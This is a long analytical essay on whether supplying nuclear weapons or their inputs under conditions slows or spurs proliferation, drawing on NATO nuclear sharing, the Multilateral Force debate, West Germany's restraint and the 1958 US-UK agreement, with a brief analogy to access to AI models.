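# Controlled supply of weapons technology and its effect on proliferation

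## The question and the two opposing arguments

In controlled supply, the holder of a weapon provides the weapon, the inputs for making it, or the use of it, and keeps some power over what the recipient does with it. The best-known case is the American nuclear bombs kept in allied countries in Europe since the 1950s. Governments have also supplied reactors and armed drones under conditions, and a few companies now let selected customers use AI models without handing over the models. In each case, a few actors hold something powerful that others want. The holders can supply it under conditions, or refuse and risk the others building their own.

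Refusing to supply weapons technology seldom determines whether a state acquires it. According to *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a mid-1980s text from the US National Academies, most states could eventually produce a nuclear weapon if they wanted one badly enough, and technical controls can delay such a state but not stop it.

The question of which course leads to more independent holders is old, but it became pressing in Washington in the mid-1960s, after France and China had tested nuclear devices and some officials wanted to make exceptions for chosen friends. William Foster, then head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, replied in print in 1965. He doubted that the United States could control the spread as selectively as it liked, or stay out of a conflict in which nuclear weapons mattered (Dalton, *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, 2026). The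 idea has since returned as "friendly proliferation", meaning that the United States might permit or help some allies to acquire nuclear arms. For *Friendly Proliferation*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, researchers interviewed 42 American experts. Of these, 21 opposed the idea, and 19 thought that opinion had moved in its favour over the past five to ten years.

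### Three senses of proliferation

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "proliferation", which can mean an increase in the number of actors that possess a weapon, that control its use, or that are able to build one. Possession here means custody, where an actor keeps the weapon in its own stores under its own guards. Control of use means the authority to order the weapon fired, which an actor with custody may not have.

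A single act can push these counts in opposite directions. When the United States stores a bomb at an allied air base under American guard, the ally becomes a host, but no new state has learned to build a bomb. If the ally then closes its own design office, the number of likely builders falls. Yet the ally's pilots may train to deliver the bomb, and in a war the American president might release it to them. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (van Hooft, 2026) reports that China and Russia object to this arrangement because, they argue, several new nuclear-armed states would exist at the moment of release. Van Hooft answers that the hosts have no operational control in peacetime, and that any use would need permission from both the American president and European leaders.

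A fuel plant has the opposite effect. Enrichment raises the proportion of the fissionable isotope uranium-235 in uranium, to a low level for most power reactors and a high level for bombs. Reprocessing chemically extracts plutonium, the other bomb material, from used reactor fuel. A state that acquires either kind of plant does not possess or control a weapon, but it can make the one essential ingredient of a nuclear weapon. The National Academies judged that a state with that material and even modest nuclear competence should not find it too difficult to make a simple fission weapon. Such plants, materials and skills make up a latent capability, which would let a state build a weapon quickly if it decided to.

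The experts CSIS interviewed defined friendly proliferation in different ways. Thirty-two described an ally building its own arsenal from scratch, five described a latent capability, and four described an arrangement that would give allies more control over American weapons, or even the weapons themselves.

### Four forms of supply

What a holder supplies matters as much as whether it supplies anything. Schofield, in *Strategic Nuclear Sharing*, uses a deliberately wide definition that takes in warheads, materials, know-how, trained people and delivery vehicles, and even counts permissiveness, where a state could have stopped another's programme and let it go on. For counting holders, four forms need separating:

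- **A weapon in the supplier's custody.** The recipient hosts it and may train to use it, but cannot fire it until the supplier hands it over.
- **A weapon sold outright.** The recipient possesses it and decides on its use. It may still be unable to make a second one, and the supplier's remaining power lies in spare parts, training and the prospect of further sales.
- **Inputs for making it.** These include enriched uranium, machinery, designs and instruction. No weapon changes hands, but the recipient's ability to build goes up.
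- **Its use as a service.** The supplier keeps the weapon and acts on the recipient's behalf. The nuclear umbrella is of this kind: a nuclear-armed state promises to use its own weapons, if need be, in an ally's defence. Access to an AI model that runs on its developer's computers is another case.

These forms are harder to distinguish for software, because anyone who obtains a copy of a program can make more copies, while buying a bomb does not give the buyer the means to produce more. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, points out that the software of autonomous weapons spreads easily through copying, whereas the hardware for large swarms may require the resources of a large actor.

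### The argument for supply

Supply prevents proliferation only if three conditions all hold. First, the recipient must want the weapon's effect rather than the ability to make it. On this view, a threatened state wants its enemy deterred and cares little whose bomb does it, so supply makes the state less inclined to build its own. This is called the substitution effect. Van Hooft lists West Germany, Italy, Norway, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among the countries that considered or began weapons programmes between the 1950s and the 1970s, and he regards American guarantees, including nuclear sharing, as crucial in dissuading allies.

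A state that had this protection, believed in it and still built its own bomb would count against this premise. Britain and France are the obvious candidates. According to a Hoover Institution essay, both had excellent guarantees and acquired the bomb for the great-power status it seemed to confer. That overstates how safe they felt. Van Hooft thinks Europeans had good reasons to doubt that American leaders would risk their own country's survival to defend them, especially after Sputnik showed in 1957 that Soviet rockets could reach the United States. But Britain tested its first bomb five years before Sputnik, so Sputnik cannot explain the British decision.

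The recipient must also trust the supply. Denis Healey, British defence minister in the 1960s, reckoned that American retaliation needed only five per cent credibility to deter the Russians but ninety-five per cent to reassure the Europeans (quoted by Sukin in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*). Trust is also central to Monteiro and Debs (2014), *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*. In their reading of history, only very powerful states and weak states without ironclad guarantees decide that the bomb is essential to their security. If states with doubtful guarantees abstained from seeking the bomb as often as states with firm ones, trust would not explain their restraint.

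Sukin questions whether more trust in a guarantor always helps. A guarantor that is plainly ready to fight may frighten the ally whose territory would be the battlefield, and the ally may then want its own weapons to have some say. In spring 2021 she gave 1,233 people in the United Kingdom a scenario in which Russia attacked a NATO country, and varied how credible the American guarantee appeared. She found little sign that credible guarantees substituted for national weapons. Instead, they raised fears of being dragged into an American-led war and increased support for spending on British nuclear forces. This result counts against the case for supply, but it concerns public opinion in a country that already has nuclear weapons, so it bears more directly on the size of an existing arsenal than on whether a new one appears.

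Finally, supply must be less of a burden to the recipient than its own programme would be. Dalton describes how a programme exposes a state to years of air strikes, sabotage and sanctions while the weapons are unfinished. He thinks this danger would ease only once the state had perhaps 100 or more weapons in an arsenal able to survive attack. But supply can bring dependence. Schofield concludes that states give nuclear expertise to others in their own sphere of influence only if they can make them permanently dependent. The premise would be false if a recipient turned down reliable supply because it considered dependence worse than a programme. States that already own fuel plants are the most likely to do this, because they have paid for much of a programme.

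Trager applies the same reasoning to lethal autonomous weapons. Since some powerful states will not give them up, he suggests authorising a few actors to develop them and offering security guarantees to those who abstain. The authorised actors would then have a reason to police everyone else.

### The argument against supply

Opponents of supply need only one of their premises to be true, provided its effect is large enough to cancel the gains from substitution.

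Opponents argue that recipients can use the skills they gain from civil nuclear help to make weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the odds. In Iran, for example, covert reprocessing experiments between 1988 and 1992 used fuel pellets irradiated in a research reactor, according to a post published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The United States has tried to keep enrichment and reprocessing technology even from its closest partners (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). The premise would fail if states that received plants and training were no more likely to seek a bomb than similar states that did not. It is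 strongest against supplying inputs and very weak against offering a nuclear umbrella, which gives an ally no knowledge of how to make weapons.

Suppliers can also lose control, either to the recipient or to a later one. Dalton recalls that Washington overlooked Pakistan's weapons work in the 1980s because it wanted help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and Pakistan's programme later became a source of technology for North Korea, Iran and Libya. Soviet aid, given before the two countries fell out, helped China get the bomb. Dalton thinks a state that has the bomb will probably keep it permanently, even though its friendships may change. But both examples concern a state that acquired its own means of production, so they are much weaker evidence about bombs that stay under the supplier's guard. For that form of supply, a long record of hosts never seizing stationed weapons, even during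 coups and quarrels, would refute the premise that control is lost.

Supply may also make a rival of the supplied state want a weapon that it did not want before, which is the neighbour effect. Hoell (2026) treats very selective proliferation to one or a few allies as a plausible option, but calls it "highly debatable" whether this could happen without a cascade. Dalton expects that a nuclear-armed South Korea or Japan would lead North Korea to seek offsetting capabilities and China to enlarge its regional nuclear forces. Those reactions would be dangerous, but they would not add to the number of nuclear-armed states, because North Korea and China already have the bomb. The premise is that supply leads rivals without a weapon to start seeking one. It would be false if neighbours of supplied states did so no more often than neighbours of comparable unsupplied states. A fair comparison also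 includes the alarm that a refused state causes by building its own bomb.

The last premise is that the supplier may cut off a recipient, which then builds in haste. It is the counterpart of the trust premise, because a recipient that fears a cut-off will prepare for one. Van Hooft expects that as American guarantees weaken, few states will rush to build a bomb, because they would be unlikely to escape detection, but more will make technical preparations. If he is right, withdrawal first increases the number of states that could build a bomb quickly, and perhaps only later the number that have one. The premise would be false if recipients that lost their supply carried on as before.

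### An invented example

Made-up figures can show how the two arguments weigh against each other. Suppose that ten states each have a 30 per cent chance of building a weapon if the holder refuses them, and that ten neighbours each have a 10 per cent chance. Supplying the ten states cuts their chance to 10 per cent, but it also creates a 5 per cent chance per recipient that control of the supplied weapon is lost. Each loss adds one holder.

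| Expected new holders (invented figures) | Refusal | Supply, neighbours unmoved | Supply, neighbours alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that wanted the weapon and build it | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Lost control | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neighbours that build | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Total | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |

In the last column, the neighbours' chance rises from 10 to 25 per cent, which cancels the whole gain from supply. The total number of holders is the same with or without supply, but the holders differ, and most of the new builders are now rivals of the supplier's friends. Counting only those able to build, the total is still slightly lower with supply, at 3.5 compared with 4 without it.

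In general, supply lowers the expected total when *s* > *c* + *kr*, where *s* is the fall in each recipient's chance of building, *c* is the chance of lost control, *k* is the number of neighbours per recipient, and *r* is the rise in each neighbour's chance of building. With the figures above, *r* has to stay below 15 percentage points, or below 7.5 if each recipient has two neighbours.

The risk that the supplier will cut off supply also narrows the margin. If there is a one in four chance of a cut-off, and a recipient that is cut off has a 50 per cent chance of building, the recipients' average chance rises from 10 to 20 per cent. With one neighbour each, supply then breaks even if it raises the neighbours' chance from 10 to just 15 per cent.

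### Why the evidence is hard to read

Nobody can take the real values of these quantities directly from history, because suppliers do not pick recipients at random. In a separate article on suppliers' motives, Fuhrmann found that states give civil nuclear aid to strengthen allies, to draw closer to the enemies of their enemies, and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. Weapons follow a similar pattern. More than twenty states have hosted foreign nuclear weapons since 1945. In *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) attribute the deployments up to 2000 mainly to protecting allies and projecting military power, with nonproliferation playing little role. In a doctoral dissertation on American deployments, Sorg puts more weight on the wish to reassure allies.

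These motives can bias a comparison in either direction. An ally under threat is more likely both to receive protection and to want a bomb, which makes supply look worse than it is. A close, contented ally may receive protection even though it would never have built a bomb, which makes supply look better than it is. A state may also receive a firmer guarantee because it started a weapons programme, so causation can run in reverse. Phillips, in *Securing guarantees*, argues that proliferation both shapes guarantees and responds to them.

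The other obstacle is that nobody can observe what a supplied state would have done without the supply. The substitution effect predicts that a protected ally will not build nuclear weapons, but an ally that was never tempted to build them would behave the same way. American governments also used civil nuclear aid and coercion alongside guarantees, so a programme that did stop has several possible causes. Interviews and archives are of limited help because, as Narang writes of nuclear umbrellas, the beliefs of client states are impossible to observe directly and easy to misrepresent.

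The statistical studies disagree. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines statistics on many countries with a case study of South Korea and finds that guarantees significantly reduce the inclination to proliferate. Sukin, reviewing the cross-country work, calls its findings contradictory and objects that such studies use formal defence pacts as a stand-in for guarantees. An ally may not believe that a pact will be honoured. Single cases in which the supply changed while the threat stayed roughly the same are more informative, because the recipient's earlier conduct serves as the comparison.

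## American nuclear weapons for NATO allies and the plan for a Multilateral Force

West Germany comes close to being such a case. From 1954 to 1966 it faced roughly the same Soviet threat, while the American nuclear supply changed several times. The United States first brought in bombs for American units, then offered bombs for German aircraft to carry, proposed a fleet that West Germany would partly own, and finally gave it a seat on a planning committee. If supply restrained West Germany, its interest in a bomb should have changed as the supply did.

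### The stockpile

*The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) traces the American deployments to a military estimate, reached by 1951, that the Soviet Union and its allies could overwhelm Western Europe with conventional forces. Nuclear weapons seemed the only way to offset this advantage. The United States committed shorter-range weapons to NATO's defence in July 1953, and the first atomic weapons arrived in Europe in September 1954. At this stage, keeping allies from building their own bombs was at most a secondary aim.

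President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to do more than station American nuclear weapons in allied countries. He regarded the American army's presence in Europe as temporary and thought that Europeans would need the same kinds of weapons as the Soviet army to defend themselves one day. He also disliked treating allies as second-class members of NATO. In February 1960 he told reporters that the United States should not deny its allies what a potential enemy already had. But the Atomic Energy Act, the American law on nuclear materials and weapons, did not let him give the weapons away, so he could only place them as close to allied control as the law allowed.

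According to Alberque, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 and the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe pushed France and West Germany to discuss nuclear sharing between themselves, and their talks put pressure on the United States to make an offer. That November the American Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for custody arrangements that would make the weapons available for "timely and effective use". In December the NATO heads of government met in Paris and agreed to establish stocks of nuclear warheads for the alliance's defence and to put intermediate-range missiles at the disposal of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, the American general who commands NATO's forces there. By 1960 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe.

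### Dual-key control, and how weak it was at first

Under a dual-key arrangement, the ally owned and crewed the aircraft, gun or missile, and the United States owned the warhead. On paper, the weapon passed from one to the other in four steps:

1. In peacetime, American soldiers guarded the warhead in a store at or near the allied base, while the allied crew trained without it.
2. In a war, the American president released the warhead to the Supreme Allied Commander.
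3. The American custodians then let the crew join the warhead to the allied aircraft or missile and arm it.
4. The crew carried out the attack on orders from NATO's command, provided that its own government had not held it back.

Either government could prevent the weapon from being fired by refusing its part. The name was most literal for the Thor missiles that Britain hosted from 1958, where a British officer and an American officer each had to turn a key. The American veto mattered more, however, because it left an ally with no nuclear weapons to use, unless that ally was Britain or, from 1960, France, which had their own. If an ally refused, the United States still had thousands of other weapons.

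Alberque describes this as total American control until the president released the weapons, which is legally correct. Practice at the air bases was looser because the plans required speed. Soviet missiles could have destroyed an airfield within minutes, so by about 1960 NATO kept some allied fighter-bombers on alert with American bombs already attached. This meant that the third step had partly happened before the second. Members of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases late in 1960 with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found allied pilots sitting in loaded aircraft on the runway, where a single American sentry with a rifle was responsible for maintaining American custody.

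Historians disagree about whether this loose custody was careless. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace*, argues that Eisenhower accepted it because he meant the allies to have something close to effective control. The need for speed would have led to much the same arrangements without that intention, so conditions on the runways don't show whether he had it. Better evidence for Trachtenberg's reading comes from Eisenhower's remarks about allies and his administration's interest in giving the Supreme Commander advance authority to use the weapons.

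The remedy was a coded lock, which Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, had recommended in a 1958 study of accidental and unauthorised detonations. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The device, later called a permissive action link, prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. Early models were simple combination locks, and later ones disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. The American command holds the code and sends it to the base only with the order to release the weapon, so a pilot who takes off without permission or a colonel who seizes the store cannot detonate the bomb.

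The lock delays unauthorized use of a weapon but cannot prevent it forever. A government with competent physicists that kept a seized bomb for months might bypass the lock, or remove the fissile material and build a new weapon. The lock therefore greatly reduced the danger of a rash act by a few people, but was less effective against deliberate theft by a state.

The locks also had a drawback that bears on the substitution effect. The Hudson Institute's *NATO Nuclear Sharing and the INF Analogy* describes sharing as a way to let allies such as Germany feel that they could use nuclear weapons if their existence were at stake, without actually having any. A loosely guarded bomb supports that feeling much better than a locked one. If allies had valued sharing mainly for the control it might give them in an emergency, the locks should have revived their interest in national weapons, but no host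 state is known to have started a weapons programme in response.

### The plan for a jointly owned fleet

American officials nevertheless expected many new nuclear states. According to an account published by Harvard's Belfer Center, an early study group thought that twelve countries were technically able to start a successful weapons programme in the near future and that eight more could follow shortly. Seven of the twenty belonged to NATO, including West Germany and Italy. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told Kennedy that eight more states would have the bomb within ten years. A month later Kennedy said publicly that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25 nuclear-armed nations.

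These figures turned out so high because they measured technical ability and gave little weight to whether a government wanted the bomb. But they explain why Washington looked so urgently for something better than the dual-key bombs. General Lauris Norstad, then Supreme Allied Commander, proposed that NATO itself should have a nuclear force. Time's *NATO 15 Trigger Fingers* reported a cool reception. The French indicated that President Charles de Gaulle would go on building his own bomb in any case. The plan also needed a change in American law. Norway's Finn Moe asked, "Fifteen fingers on one trigger?", and nobody could say how fifteen governments would consult one another in the few minutes a modern war might allow.

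Robert Bowie, a Harvard professor who had run policy planning at the State Department, made the fullest case for a joint force in a 1960 report to the department. He thought more national arsenals would be expensive, militarily weak and divisive. He argued that West Germany would not indefinitely accept a lower rank than Britain and France, and that the alliance might not survive if it followed their example. Joint ownership would give West Germany a share in a nuclear force without an arsenal of its own. Bowie wanted crews of mixed nationality so that no government could withdraw a ship, since its own sailors would be a minority on board.

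The United States told its allies of the plan for a Multilateral Force on 16 December 1960. The plan became public two years later, after Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, met at Nassau, where Kennedy also agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles. The Nassau communiqué allowed for bombers, submarines and tactical weapons, but in February 1963 Kennedy switched to surface ships. Negotiators then discussed a fleet of 25 ships, each carrying eight Polaris missiles. The participants would jointly own and fund the fleet, with West Germany ready to pay around two-fifths of the cost, and no missile could be fired without American consent. To show that mixed crews could work, sailors from several NATO navies served together on an American destroyer in 1964 and 1965.

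Alberque describes the political purpose as giving West Germany a greater voice in decisions on nuclear use while preventing an independent German deterrent. The American veto made it hard to do both. A permanent veto would leave Germany paying for a large part of a missile fleet that it could not fire without American consent, a restriction that already applied to the bombs on its airfields. But some American supporters hinted that the veto could lapse once Europe had united, which would make the fleet a possible route to a weapon that Germans helped to control. No draft resolved this, because the ambiguity helped make the plan acceptable to the West German government.

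### The objections and the end of the plan

Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, feared that a West Germany inside a joint force would first get the rule of unanimity changed to a majority vote "and thus eliminate the US veto". He did not object to the existing dual-key arrangements. In October 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his allies that he would not oppose NATO's nuclear sharing so long as a non-proliferation agreement restrained West Germany. Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, was furious and wanted any treaty to ban multilateral forces by name. Soviet statements then hardened, and by December 1964 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, was saying that such a force in any form would be a hostile act.

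This is useful evidence on the neighbour effect. West Germany's eastern neighbours were alarmed and protested loudly, but none is known to have started a weapons programme because of the plan. Some of Kennedy's advisers had thought that Moscow might copy it, but Gomułka told Khrushchev that such forces would bring the Warsaw Pact no advantage, and the Soviet Union did not want to give its own allies a say. Gomułka did not mind, however, if China and other communist states acquired the bomb to weaken American dominance. Khrushchev disagreed. The alarm therefore led to diplomatic pressure and, in Warsaw, greater tolerance of proliferation elsewhere. Soviet power over its allies probably explains much of why it went no further, and the result might be different where neighbouring states are freer.

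Western opponents of the fleet had other reasons. The French thought that it would strengthen American leadership of NATO and draw West Germany away from them. Time's *The Allies After Nassau* reported that the multilateral deterrent made immediate sense for both Britain and Germany, and quoted an American official who called the small British and French forces "just a damned nuisance". But support faded in London. The British had wanted submarines and bombers, suspected that West Germany had influenced the switch to surface ships, and disliked giving West Germany access to nuclear weapons in peacetime.

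In the autumn of 1964 the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, damaged his own cause by suggesting, first privately and then in public, that West Germany and the United States could share nuclear weapons bilaterally if the alliance could not agree. President Lyndon Johnson warned him against the idea. The Multilateral Force had been meant to contain German demands but had now led to a larger one, and American promotion of the plan may have created some of the demand it was supposed to satisfy.

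Johnson had given the fleet qualified support while telling officials not to try "to shove the project down the throats" of the allies. In December 1964 he stopped all pressure on them, and he leaked his own classified instruction to a newspaper so that both the Soviets and the plan's supporters in the State Department would believe it. The British then proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force, which would have combined most of their bombers and their Polaris submarines with American submarines and a smaller mixed-crew element. The Bavarian politician Franz Josef Strauss joked that one nonexistent fleet had sunk another. Johnson saw that whatever satisfied the British would repel the Germans, and vice versa.

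### Consultation in place of hardware

McNamara proposed a much more modest alternative to the Multilateral Force at a meeting of defence ministers in Paris that ended on 1 June 1965. He suggested a special committee on how allies might take part in nuclear planning. Ten countries joined, and in November the committee began work in three groups, on intelligence and data, communications, and planning. The planning group had five members: the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Turkey. Its ministers met in Washington in February 1966 and reviewed the Soviet nuclear threat, the forces available, existing plans and the likely outcomes of a nuclear war. In April they drew up a programme of work that included targets and objectives. The three groups merged that December to form the Nuclear Planning Group, which has remained NATO's forum for these questions.

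Members of this group learn what the weapons are for and can argue about it, but they gain neither custody of the weapons nor the power to fire them. Moscow protested even at this, saying that it would give West Germany a hand in strategy and control. American officials could not tell whether the complaint was sincere. Some people in Bonn and in parts of the State Department still wanted a fleet, and the United States at first left that possibility open, but West Germany joined the group without receiving any ships.

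West Germany's acceptance of consultation suggests that it had wanted a say in decisions about its territory, since a committee offers little to a state that needs to be able to fire nuclear weapons on its own. It had good reason to fear that an ally would make those decisions without it, because many of the shorter-range weapons would have exploded on German soil. Frühling and O'Neil (2017) argue more generally that America's allies have used nuclear cooperation for a wide range of objectives, which an analysis that looks only at deterring the enemy underplays.

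### Wohlstetter's argument against national forces

While Washington was still debating fleets, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *Nuclear Sharing: NATO and the N+1 Country* (1961) that a national bomb would do little good for an ally or its alliance. He observed that each country that has nuclear weapons, or is about to get them, thinks the danger lies with the next one, the "N+1" country of his subtitle. Wohlstetter thought the trouble started with the Nth country, even if it was a friend.

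Wohlstetter distinguished between having bombs and having a deterrent. An enemy that strikes first can destroy bombs on the ground, so a force deters only if enough of it would survive to hit back. He had learned how hard this was to achieve in the early 1950s, when his team at RAND studied attacks on the bases of the US Strategic Air Command, then the most powerful bomber force in the world. The team found that as few as thirty 40-kiloton bombs could have a devastating effect. A European force would have fewer bases, closer to the Soviet Union, and a much smaller budget. Protecting it would take money from the conventional forces that the alliance also needed, but if it were left vulnerable it would invite attack in a crisis.

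In a 1967 lecture, Wohlstetter observed that even a perfect national force would leave countries without a bomb in need of protection from nuclear threats, and that arming everybody was a poor way to provide it. Roberts, in *Rethinking N + 1*, writes that Wohlstetter's 1961 article concluded that the American umbrella was the answer to the security needs of NATO's potential next nuclear states. Wohlstetter expected disarmament only to feed Soviet ambitions, but he saw a role for export controls and modest arms control.

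Later events support the central claim fairly well. Officials in the late 1950s had predicted that West Germany would have nuclear weapons in the early 1960s unless there was a multilateral force. The force was never created, but the American nuclear umbrella remained and West Germany built no nuclear weapons. No NATO member has built them since France did. France left the alliance's integrated military command in 1966, which fits the warning about cohesion, but de Gaulle would probably have withdrawn anyway because his quarrel with American leadership went well beyond nuclear weapons.

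The military part of Wohlstetter's argument has held up less well. He underrated how survivable a small force could become, which weakens his case for relying on the United States. Britain sent missile submarines on patrol in 1968 and France did so in the early 1970s. Because these submarines are very hard to find, a surprise attack could not easily destroy either country's force. By 1974 the allies were formally acknowledging that the British and French forces contributed to deterrence. This reflects the view of an ally's bomb as a "second centre of decision-making", which Hoell contrasts with the view of it as an "Nth country problem". On the first view, an enemy who doubts that the United States would act must still consider that Britain or France might. Submarines do not weaken Wohlstetter's objection that a national force does not protect neighbouring countries, since France's allies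 must still ask whether France would act to defend them, as they already ask about the United States.

### Why West Germany built no bomb

The strongest evidence against the substitution effect comes from 1957 and 1958, when West Germany pursued nuclear cooperation with France and Italy even though American weapons had been on its soil since 1955. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had promised in 1954 that his country would not manufacture nuclear weapons on its own territory, which left room for making them elsewhere. In November 1957 the defence ministers of the three countries agreed on joint weapons research and production that included military uses of nuclear energy. In April 1958, four months after NATO had approved the stockpile, they settled how to divide the cost of a uranium enrichment plant in France. De Gaulle stopped the project soon after he returned to power that June, because he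 wanted a French bomb and did not intend to share it.

The talks show that hosting another country's bombs is not enough to satisfy a government. They are not evidence that sharing failed, because for West Germany it had hardly begun. The American weapons in Germany in 1957 were there for American units, and West Germany joined dual-key arrangements only after its parliament voted in March 1958 to equip its forces with delivery systems for American nuclear weapons. The talks may also have been partly a means of bargaining with Washington, and if Alberque is right that they helped to produce the American offer, the bargaining succeeded.

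After 1958 West German leaders talked about nuclear access often enough to worry people on both sides of the Cold War, but they did not start a national weapons programme. Possible explanations include American supply and American pressure. In the 2015 article *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gene Gerzhoy argues that guarantees alone did not restrain West Germany and that Washington had to threaten it with military abandonment. West Germany's 1954 promise already limited what it could do at home, and the NPT, which it signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975, ruled out the remaining options. Soviet hostility also made an attempt dangerous. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, where Soviet forces could put pressure on it at will, and a West German bomb programme would have given Moscow a reason to do so.

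Fear of Moscow was not enough by itself to hold West Germany back, because Soviet hostility was already intense in 1957 and Bonn still went to the talks with Paris and Rome. If a share in the hardware had been what restrained West Germany, the collapse of the joint fleet should have revived a national project, but it did not. The remaining explanations are the American guarantee and American pressure. They are hard to separate, since Washington could threaten to withdraw its protection only because West Germany had come to rely on it. The case therefore supports the argument for supply, though its advocates do not always mention that protection restrained West Germany partly by making it vulnerable to American pressure.

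West Germany's restraint applied far more to possessing and controlling nuclear weapons than to being able to build them. Between mid-1968 and spring 1976, the United States exported 2,710 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 349 kilograms of separated plutonium to West Germany for civil research.

### Sharing in Europe in 2025 and 2026

Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey are generally understood to host American nuclear bombs today. Outside estimates put the total at about 100, compared with thousands in the Cold War. Canada gave up its nuclear role in 1984, and the United States removed its last bombs from Greece in 2001. Neither country went on to develop its own weapon, which again suggests that the wider guarantee matters more than having bombs stationed in the country. In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy twelve F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear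 mission, so a state with its own arsenal will again train to carry American bombs. Press reports in July 2025 said that American bombs had also returned to Lakenheath air base in England, but neither government confirmed this.

Russia now has the same type of arrangement with Belarus. President Vladimir Putin announced in March 2023 that he would station tactical nuclear weapons in the country, which had sent its last Soviet warheads back to Russia in 1996. Russia keeps custody of the weapons, while Belarus has adapted aircraft and missiles to carry them and trained crews. Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, says that dozens of warheads have arrived, but there is little public evidence for this. The legality of both arrangements under the NPT is one of the most divisive questions in the field, according to the Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*.

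Poland's reaction to the Russian deployment is the clearest recent example of the neighbour effect. In June 2023 Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki asked to join NATO's nuclear sharing, citing the deployment as a reason. President Andrzej Duda repeated the request in March 2025. The same month Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland should look at possibilities connected with nuclear weapons. Poland first asked to share its ally's weapons, and the talk of going further came later, when confidence in Washington was falling.

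Betts (2025) thinks that the nuclear dilemma NATO faced in the 1950s has returned. Like Dalton, he stresses the danger that an ally would be attacked before its weapons were finished. He adds that an ally's own force may undermine the alliance, and that the ally would be penalised for leaving the NPT, a penalty that did not exist in Adenauer's time. Those drawbacks make an offer of protection from an existing nuclear power more attractive, and France and Britain have both come forward. In March 2025 President Emmanuel Macron opened a debate on whether French weapons should protect European partners. In July, Britain and France declared that their forces would remain independent but could be coordinated, and that both countries would respond to any extreme threat to Europe.

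In March 2026 Macron went further, announcing a larger French arsenal and inviting partners, including Germany and Poland, to take part in nuclear exercises and temporarily host French nuclear-capable aircraft. The French president alone still decides whether to use the weapons. The partners would get no second key and no warheads for their own aircraft, which is less than the United States gave West Germany at the end of the 1950s.

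## Britain supplied, France refused

Britain and France can offer nuclear protection to other Europeans today because each built a bomb when American law forbade helping them. From 1958 the United States gave Britain weapon designs, a submarine reactor and eventually missiles, but it withheld nearly all of this from France until the 1970s. The two countries had similar means and faced the same enemy, so comparing them comes close to testing the effects of supply against those of refusal. The test is imperfect because Britain was more than seven years ahead of France and American governments trusted Britain more.

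### The 1946 law and the British bomb

British scientists worked on the American bomb during the war, under an agreement that Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt made at Quebec in 1943. Congress ended the partnership with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The Act barred the new Atomic Energy Commission from giving fissionable material to any foreign government. Disclosing weapons data to give a foreign nation an advantage could carry up to twenty years in prison, and disclosing it with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. The Senate had not seen the Quebec agreement. According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no Act if it had.

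That article also oversimplifies by crediting the Act with leading Britain to develop its own weapons. Clement Attlee's government had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, months before the Act became law. A small group of ministers formally decided to build a bomb in January 1947, and Britain tested one off north-west Australia on 3 October 1952. In 1949 the British and American governments discussed a bargain in which American factories would make bombs for Britain and Britain would limit its own production. The talks collapsed after the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. American refusal did not keep Britain from building a bomb, and it is doubtful that a more generous policy would have, because British ministers had been reluctant to stop making weapons anyway.

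### What the 1958 agreement supplied

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, Eisenhower persuaded Congress to relax the law. *Public Law 85-479*, approved on 2 July 1958, let the president share weapon designs and bomb material, but only with a country that had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Among America's allies, only Britain qualified. An ally without a bomb could still get training and defence plans, but building one made it eligible for help with a better one. The *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, prepared for President Johnson, later recommended revising the law to remove its "implicit encouragement" to other countries to develop advanced nuclear capabilities.

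Britain and the United States signed their *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* the next day. Each would share classified weapons information when the other needed it to improve its ability to design and make warheads. An American company could sell Britain one complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, with fuel for ten years. The agreement prohibited transferring finished atomic weapons, and neither side could pass the other's secrets to a third country without permission.

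An amendment of May 1959 also let Britain buy parts of atomic weapons other than the warheads themselves and allowed nuclear materials to move in both directions, as Macmillan told Parliament (Hansard, 1959). The American reactor went into HMS *Dreadnought*, Britain's first nuclear submarine, and from March 1962 Britain tested its warheads underground in Nevada, according to Wikipedia's *1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement*.

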